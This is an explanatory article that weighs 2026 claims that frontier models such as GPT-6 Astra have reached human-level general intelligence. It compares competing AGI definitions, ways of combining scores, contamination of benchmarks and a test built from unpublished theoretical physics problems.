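# Do current AI models already approach human-level general intelligence?

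## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad cognitive ability at the human level. People disagree on how broad the ability must be and which humans set the level. For decades AGI was a research goal that few people expected to reach soon. Since late 2022, some researchers, philosophers, investors and company leaders have argued that the best existing models already have general intelligence, or very nearly do. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

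These claims concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. One common version of the argument starts from four skills, and it is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. Frontier models answer questions, prove theorems, write code and operate websites at or near the level of skilled humans.
2. These skills are all cases of one general capacity to process information.
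3. AI research (the whole work of making better AI systems, from choosing a question to running experiments and judging the results) consists of work of this kind.

People draw three different conclusions from these premises, and they often use the word "AGI" for all of them:

- Models are broad: they can do a very wide range of cognitive tasks.
- Models are at human level across that whole range.
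- Models can do AI research.

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does each of them compared with people. A system can have one without the other, so each needs its own evidence. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Showing that a model is broad therefore requires only modest success on many kinds of task, preferably including some that nobody trained it to do.

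Human-level ability across the whole range of tasks is a much stronger claim. Supporting it requires comparing models with people on a wide sample of tasks, and four skills are a small sample. Models also tend to be uneven, far above most people on some tasks and below them on others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got only about half of them right. Those figures are from early 2026 and the gap may have narrowed, but it shows why the premise about a single general capacity matters. Strength in the four skills is a reason to expect strength elsewhere only if one capacity lies behind all of them. Whether it does is a question of transfer (using what was learned on one kind of task to do another kind), which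 only experiments can settle.

The conclusion about AI research depends on the rarely stated assumption that a system which can do each part of research can do the whole. Research also takes judgement: choosing what to work on, deciding which experiment to run and working out what a result shows, often with slow or unclear feedback. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño, its in-house AI chip. With about a month left before a deadline, the team let the model keep finding optimisations instead of stopping to read what it had done, because they could verify that the design was correct. When they did read it, they found a number of optimisations that were already on their own list but that they would never have had time for. The model did useful work, but people had set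 the goal, built the verification and already thought of at least some of the ideas, so the story is better evidence of skilled execution than of research judgement.

A reader can also accept the conclusion about research and reject the one about human-level intelligence. A model that did AI research well but misread clocks would matter a great deal, even though it would not be at human level on every task.

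### How developers make a frontier model and turn it into an agent

Developers make a frontier model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average value of −log p(actual next token | all earlier tokens), which makes the tokens that actually came next more probable. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, argues that this task is special because predicting text well on any subject requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

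In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The method is easiest to apply to checkable tasks, whose results a computer can verify quickly and automatically. For example, a computer can run a proof checker on a formal proof or run tests on code. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to large-scale pretraining combined with reinforcement learning that teaches the model to connect information and carry out longer and longer tasks.

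Developers can easily generate enormous amounts of practice for theorem proving and coding, but not for choosing a good research question. Strong results in mathematics and code might therefore come from a general capacity or from very heavy practice in those areas, and the results alone do not show which.

A model by itself takes in text or images and produces an output. To operate a website, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. The harness sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request, such as opening a page or running a program. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before choosing its next step. A model that runs in such a loop is an agent. Some harnesses give the agent access to other software through connectors, which programmers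 must write separately for each application. Astra can instead use the screen, mouse and keyboard, much as a person does, and Brockman considers this its main advance.

Long tasks produce long records, so harnesses also need a way to preserve what matters. Often the agent writes notes to itself. Brockman told Stratechery that this scratchpad method had gone "unreasonably far", and that he considers it a detail whether memory sits in notes or in the weights. His interviewer was less sure, and asked whether AGI would require a model that learns continuously.

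The harness can greatly change a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, for Astra: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The fair figure depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model together with its software.

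The word "models" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean AI systems collectively or one particular model. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that, according to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra's role was to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny on 10 September. If the proof holds, it is evidence of what AI systems can do collectively, but a claim that one particular model is generally intelligent has to rest on what that model can do.

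### Who has made the claim

The claim is older than Astra, and its proponents have meant different things by it. Some early versions were mainly about breadth. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. Later that year Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the models of the time had already achieved the key property, generality, in five respects: topics, tasks, media, languages, and the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. In their view frontier models could competently perform nearly any "information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be stated and answered in ordinary language and performance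 on it can be measured. This is close to the premise about a single capacity to process information, although the measurement condition excludes much of what researchers do.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were careful not to overstate how well the models performed. They acknowledged that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented citations, and that passing a medical or law exam did not make a model fit to practise. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was general-purpose despite being slow and unreliable. Agüera y Arcas worked for Google, which had its own chatbot on the market, and Norvig was at Stanford. However, their evidence was public, and readers could check most of it by using the models.

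*2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, argues that AI had passed the average human's level of performance. Its evidence includes a score at the 52nd percentile on the SAT, the American college admission test. The writer proposed a rule of thumb that a large lab that invests enough in a task can reach average human performance on it with current techniques, but admitted that the rule was unfalsifiable. The writer was trying to warn people and had no evident product to sell. However, the examples came from separate systems for conversation, drawing, programming and the board game Diplomacy, so they could not show that any one system had broad abilities.

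Several commenters on the essay anticipated later disputes. One objected that competitive programming was a cherry-picked case, with tightly bounded problems and comprehensive test cases. Another distinguished between methods that can solve general problems and methods that can do so only after a team of leading engineers has worked on them for months. A third estimated that software had so far automated only a single-digit percentage of the work that went into AI research in 2020. That figure is now out of date, but measuring the share of research work that models can take over is still one of the more useful ways to test the argument.

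The most developed academic version appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, in a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they require breadth and strong performance within each domain, but not perfection, a body or revolutionary discoveries, and they conclude that current models meet reasonable standards for AGI. They therefore support the conclusions about breadth and level, but do not try to establish that models can do AI research. All four hold university posts, so a commercial motive is less obvious than for most other proponents. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing. The objection has some merit, since many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman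 intelligence, as Agüera y Arcas himself observed to Musser.

Investors and executives have tended to emphasise useful work. *2026*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in January of that year, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". It attributes this ability to knowledge from pretraining, reasoning at the time of use, and agents that persist with a task over many steps. Its main example is an agent that finds a job candidate in 31 minutes, dropping search strategies as they fail. The essay also includes in a list the claim that GPT-5.2 and Claude "function as AI researchers", but offers no test of it. Because the essay is written from an investor's perspective, which it acknowledges ("We are investors"), and advises founders on what to build and sell, it is better read as a view of the market than as a measurement. It also concedes that agents still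 fail.

Brockman's statements in September 2026 were more hedged than the headlines. Fried reported that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it, or the one after it. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that it was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. OpenAI's use of the term had once carried consequences under its agreement with Microsoft, but it no longer did by the time of the briefing, when OpenAI also had a product to launch.

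A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. His financial interest is a reason to look for the evidence behind the claim, though it does not make the claim false. AGI Society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

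### Who disagrees

In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers already saw the companies' predictions as marketing spin. The same month, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), which included a survey of 475 people. Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. According to The Decoder, the report pointed to weak long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for events. The survey is useful as history, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because it asked for a forecast about a method and the respondents had not seen the agents that Sequoia and Brockman later described.

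The objections to Astra are more specific. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). If Walsh is right, that is evidence against Astra being at human level across the whole range of tasks, but not against its breadth. Chen and his colleagues would reply that no individual human can do everything either. ARC Prize, whose benchmark Brockman had proudly cited, said that Astra was meaningful progress towards generalisation but that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

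Two of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term also told Musser they have doubts. Ben Goertzel said that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn and reason better than people do from much less data. Bach's objection is about how a system acquires its abilities, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already rejected objections of that type. They argued that if a system passes a well-constructed test, it should not matter how it was built. Much of the disagreement is about whether it does matter, which better benchmark scores will not resolve.

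Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it is very poorly defined. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, goes further. She told Information Age that, on the public evidence, Astra has not achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to support the judgement. OpenAI has at times described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. Her argument is a good reason to withhold the label, but not to conclude that Astra falls short, since that judgement would also need a stable definition.

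## Choosing a standard for human-level generality

Several researchers have written definitions of AGI precise enough to apply, at least in part, although Rebecca Johnson's complaint that no definition is stable enough to support a verdict fairly describes how people use the word. The researchers' definitions differ on which tasks count, whose performance sets the human level, and how to combine many scores into one verdict. Changing any one of these can change the verdict from yes to no.

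Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general, if the change adds weight to tasks it does badly.

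### Which tasks count

One answer is to count every task that a computer could pose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes the history so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and gives a probability for each possible next action.
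- μ is an environment, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference computer.
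- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. For example, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

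With this approach, nobody has to pick the tasks, but nobody can use it in practice because there is no general method for computing K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends on the choice of reference computer and that simple environments dominate it. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet together they contribute almost nothing to the total. Legg and Hutter had partly anticipated the objection about the reference computer, noting that switching computers changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so even a ten-bit change alters the weight about a thousandfold.

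The formula also doesn't specify what score counts as human-level. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a person pressing buttons, so a person's score could in principle be compared with a machine's, but nobody can calculate either score.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates intelligence from skill. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the tasks required it to generalise. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known to them in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. Chollet controls for knowledge and practice because, with unlimited amounts of either, a developer can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that hardly generalises.

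Joscha Bach's objection that frontier models have to read the entire internet is relevant under this definition, but not under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, which is based only on what a system can do. Chollet's definition seems well suited to research, where new problems keep coming up, but applying it strictly to a frontier model would require estimating how much relevant material was in the model's training data.

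A third approach is to list the abilities that people have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The paper gives ten abilities equal weight. Three consist largely of what people learn at school (general knowledge, literacy and mathematics), and three concern memory (holding information in mind, storing it for the long term and retrieving it later). The other four are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing and speed.

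Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) has a different list of ten faculties, made up of eight basic ones (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them (problem solving and social cognition). Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. Mathematics is a tenth of the score on Hendrycks's list but not a separate faculty on this one, so a model that is very strong in mathematics benefits less from it here. Burnell and colleagues also leave out speed, because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it separately.

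The case for such lists is that humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence. The main risk is that a list leaves out a necessary ability. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, guesses in *Do we already have AGI?* that even scoring 100% on Hendrycks's list would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to turn into a test.

A standard can also be based on work instead of abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition is the closest to what employers and governments need to know. In the 2023 DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues raise two problems with using economic value as a yardstick. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price.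 A system also has to be in use before it produces economic value, and laws or social resistance could keep a capable system out of use. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can be worth a great deal.

The last approach is to name a few demanding tasks and see whether a system can do them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, proposed five in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. He later drew up a list of ten with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. According to AGI Society, they said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A list like this is easy to understand and hard to reinterpret afterwards. But Morris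 and colleagues say that failure on the original five may show that a system is not an AGI, while it is unclear whether success would show that it is one.

### Which people set the level

Morris and colleagues' framework is a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis gives the level of performance:

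| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
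| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold at predicting protein structures | None |

(There is also a level 0, for software that involves no AI.)

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction makes a large difference to a system's ranking. Suppose one adult in a hundred can translate Finnish contracts, and a system translates them better than the weakest fifth of those people. The system is at the 20th percentile of translators but outperforms more than 99% of all adults.

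Todd argues for using skilled people, because employers hire specialists, not random members of the public. That is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether AI can take over a job. However, each task has different specialists, and no single person matches the median specialist at translation, surgery, tax law and theorem proving. Every human would fail a standard that required this across most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult partly to avoid measuring AI against everyone's combined knowledge and skills. Their label is a little misleading, though, because they explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, so an ordinary graduate could fall short of it.

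Burnell and colleagues propose a standard closer to the ordinary person, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree, in American terms). They want to capture the whole range of human ability while including the knowledge that adults usually need in practice. The standard varies even within one researcher's work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the 2007 formula, which makes no human comparison, the 2023 grid, which uses skilled adults, and the 2026 list, which uses the educated public.

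A higher standard requires a system to match the best people in each field. Todd mentions such a milestone from the forecasting group AI Futures, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is far above what most people mean by human-level, but it may be the relevant standard for some parts of AI research if progress depends heavily on a few exceptional researchers. AI Futures has a separate milestone for a system that can fully automate AI research and development. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish such a system, which they call "Recursive AI", from AGI and say it could arrive before or after AGI.

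A commenter on Todd's essay objected to all human comparisons because people's abilities vary enormously with the tools and time they have. A mathematician can do much more with pencil and paper than without, and still more with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues' solution is to give people the same tools and instructions as the AI system. This is sensible, but it makes a published human score hard to interpret without the test conditions.

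### How to combine the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability up to ten points and added them up. Their results for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) are now mainly of historical interest, but they are a clear example of an uneven profile:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
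| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the scores in the 2025 paper.

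Adding up points lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at zero averages 90%, which sounds close to human-level. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% on their own total with nothing for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

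Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average with a family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. For a system with nine perfect scores, the results depend on the tenth as follows:

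| Tenth ability | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, so the result doesn't rely on a single value. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure and GPT-4 gets 7%. GPT-5's ordinary average in Fourati's paper is 58%, based on an earlier version of Hendrycks's scores.

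Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, but the particular numbers should not carry much weight. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score. If that replacement were a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 8%. Fourati also points out that the combined scores are close to the models' results on some difficult reasoning benchmarks, such as GPT-5's 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2. But this compares only two models on selected tests, and the percentages mean different things, so the closeness could easily be a coincidence.

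Giving zero to any system that lacks one ability is also too strict. A blind person with full marks on everything non-visual would score zero under a geometric mean, but nobody would conclude that the person lacks general intelligence. Losing the ability to form new memories seems much more damaging to general competence than losing sight. Neither equal weights nor a geometric mean captures this difference, so someone has to judge which abilities are essential.

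Morris and colleagues instead require a system to reach a given level on most tasks, so a competent AGI could still do badly at some. The Marcus–Brundage rule allows up to two failures, even complete ones. Burnell and colleagues publish no total score. They would compare a system with the distribution of human scores on each faculty separately, and they regard a score below the human median on even one as a significant weakness. Reaching the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would show that a system could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

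Even within a single ability, an average can mislead. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes two systems with the same mean score, one that fails only at trivial tasks and one that fails only at the hardest. The paper suggests plotting success against difficulty. A system that does well up to some level of difficulty and then declines cleanly is more predictable, and in the paper's terms more general, than one whose successes are scattered. Users can plan around a known limit much more easily than around occasional failures at simple tasks.

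### GPT-6 Astra under these standards

The AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September 2026 claims, against a long list of proposed tests. It started from the premise that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Only earlier GPT models provided evidence on Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and on the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain.

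OpenAI reported many benchmark results for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these figures is a human percentile. A reader cannot tell whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is above or below human level without knowing how a relevant group of people would do under the same conditions.

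| Standard | Comparison | Rule | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | No fixed group | Breadth with basic competence | Yes, as for earlier models |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Open, with no agreed set of tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with secondary education | Profile of ten faculties | Open, with several tests still missing |
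| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Average of 100% | Open, with scores only for older models |
| OpenAI's charter | People doing the work | Most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Chollet | A system with equal knowledge and practice | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Favourable on one test, otherwise open |
| Marcus and Brundage | Set by each task | Eight of ten tasks | Not settled by the benchmark results |
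| Legg and Hutter | None | Weighted sum over all environments | Impossible to calculate |

Breadth and economically valuable work are the standards that give the most clearly different answers. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in their "Emerging AGI" category in 2023, and it would be strange to deny Astra the same label. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education, applied the charter's test in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) and concluded that the public evidence did not show superiority at most economically valuable work. His overall verdict was "Proto-AGI". Earlier, before Astra, Todd had answered no for each of the four prominent definitions he considered. Newer models may have reduced some of the weaknesses he listed, such as trouble with simple web navigation. His answer on economic work will probably hold longer, because a yes would require evidence from a very wide range of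 jobs.

The best evidence that current models approach Chollet's standard is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, where it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But that result measures efficiency only during the test and leaves out everything the model learned in training.

How memory is assessed could change the verdict under the standards based on human abilities. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notes that agents write to themselves would count. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of workarounds. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength covers for a weakness, such as giving a model a huge amount of text because it cannot store new memories. The way memory storage is scored can change the total by at most ten points under their average, but under a geometric mean it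 can make the difference between zero and a high score.

Burnell and colleagues' standard is the furthest from giving an answer. They say that existing benchmarks are insufficient, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They add that many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. A negative verdict would be easier to establish than a positive one, because a single faculty clearly below the human median would show a significant weakness.

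### Who has moved the goalposts

Each side in this debate accuses the other of changing the standard. Critics of the sceptics say they redefine intelligence whenever a machine catches up. Musser agrees that the field used to do this, redrawing the boundary to keep machines and humans apart after AI systems mastered chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. He writes that by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago.

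The opposite charge is that people who announce AGI have lowered the standard for it. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting" in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). After consulting Legg and Ben Goertzel about the original meaning of the term, they argued that it included reliability, which the models of the time lacked. Some of their examples, such as multiplying five-digit numbers, are now weak evidence about the best models, but their point about the definition does not depend on them.

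Early uses of the term "artificial general intelligence" don't settle whether it requires high performance or only generality. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, which described systems that rival or surpass the human brain and are usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. That definition clearly includes a high level of performance. Legg coined the term again independently in 2001, for a book that Goertzel co-edited. There it meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems, and learn to solve ones nobody knew about when the system was built. This wording fits better with the view that generality is what matters.

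Changing a test can also be fair. Many people once thought playing chess well required general intelligence. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But as Legg and Hutter observe, a change to the rules would have left Deep Blue useless without substantial human help, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. People learned that chess was a poor test of generality, so it was reasonable to stop using it. A revision is more suspicious when its only effect is to preserve a conclusion somebody already held.

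A charge of this kind is easier to check when the person or company committed to a standard in advance, as OpenAI did in its charter. When Brockman welcomed the AGI era in 2026, he did not say that Astra met the charter's standard. Marcus and Brundage's eight out of ten is a similar commitment on the sceptical side. If a system completes eight of those tasks and Marcus then asks for something else, the charge against him will be strong.

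## Checking the evidence on answering questions and proving theorems

The first premise of the argument is that frontier models match skilled people at answering questions, proving theorems, writing code and operating websites. The 2026 results for the first two skills are very strong. It is less clear what they show, because the tests cover only part of what scientists and mathematicians do, and several of the most famous results came from models the public cannot use.

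### Exams and leaked answers

A question-answering benchmark is a list of questions with an answer key. For years developers reported scores on a broad exam called Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, until models passed 90% and the exam no longer distinguished good models from better ones. In response, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions from subject specialists, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, and each has an unambiguous solution that a quick internet search won't find.

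GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on it with tools in September 2026. Artificial Analysis had measured 55.5% for an older model, Claude Fable 5, and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Hardly anyone could answer half of these questions across so many fields, but the specialist who wrote a question can presumably answer it. Some of the about 43% of answers marked wrong may be correct, since the experts who wrote the answer key can get hard questions wrong too.

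A high score on a public exam can also be misleading because of contamination, the leak of a test's questions and answers into a model's training data. A model that has read a question and its answer during pretraining may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Developers can remove exact copies of a test from the data, but a translation, a paraphrase or a forum discussion of the same question is harder to catch. Humanity's Last Exam is public, which exposes it to this problem.

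Unpublished questions are the best defence against memorisation, because a model cannot have memorised answers that its developer could not have collected. Epoch AI explains that CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics challenges, uses only unpublished problems for this reason. The protection weakens over time, because contributors may publish their solutions and anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the company that runs it.

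### Fifty unpublished physics problems

The most informative recent test of this kind is in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems from specialists, drawn from current research on subjects from fluid flow to quantum gravity. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

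Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed it enough to alter the answer. One problem asks for the Page time in a model of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. An earlier paper had worked out the five-dimensional case. A solver has to find that paper or know its contents, rewrite the equations for four dimensions, and write a program that solves them without failing at points where they become singular. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

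Five agents attempted every problem twice, once with web search and once without. Both times, they could write and run programs and had no hints from people.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 50 attempts with web search cost $116 in total. It failed one problem, which every other agent also failed. That problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involved some play on the wording of the question. The graders at first thought Astra had made several more errors, but when they went back to the contributors, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers were right.

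Weaker agents made a different kind of error. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM copied the five-dimensional formulas from a similar paper without adapting them, and got the wrong answer. So it is hard to explain Astra's result as looking up a similar paper and repeating it.

Agents without web search did about as well as those with it, which is also surprising because many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Knowing the literature is part of being a physicist, so this isn't damaging contamination, but it means the test measures knowledge and reasoning together.

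Both the 98% score and the comparison with people are uncertain. Each agent had one run per condition, and a standard confidence interval for 49 successes in 50 extends from about 90% to almost 100%. Some contributors had used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so a leak is possible. No group of physicists took the test under the same conditions, so the comparison with people rests on the contributors' estimates. Even with these limitations, Astra's result is not weak, because no living physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

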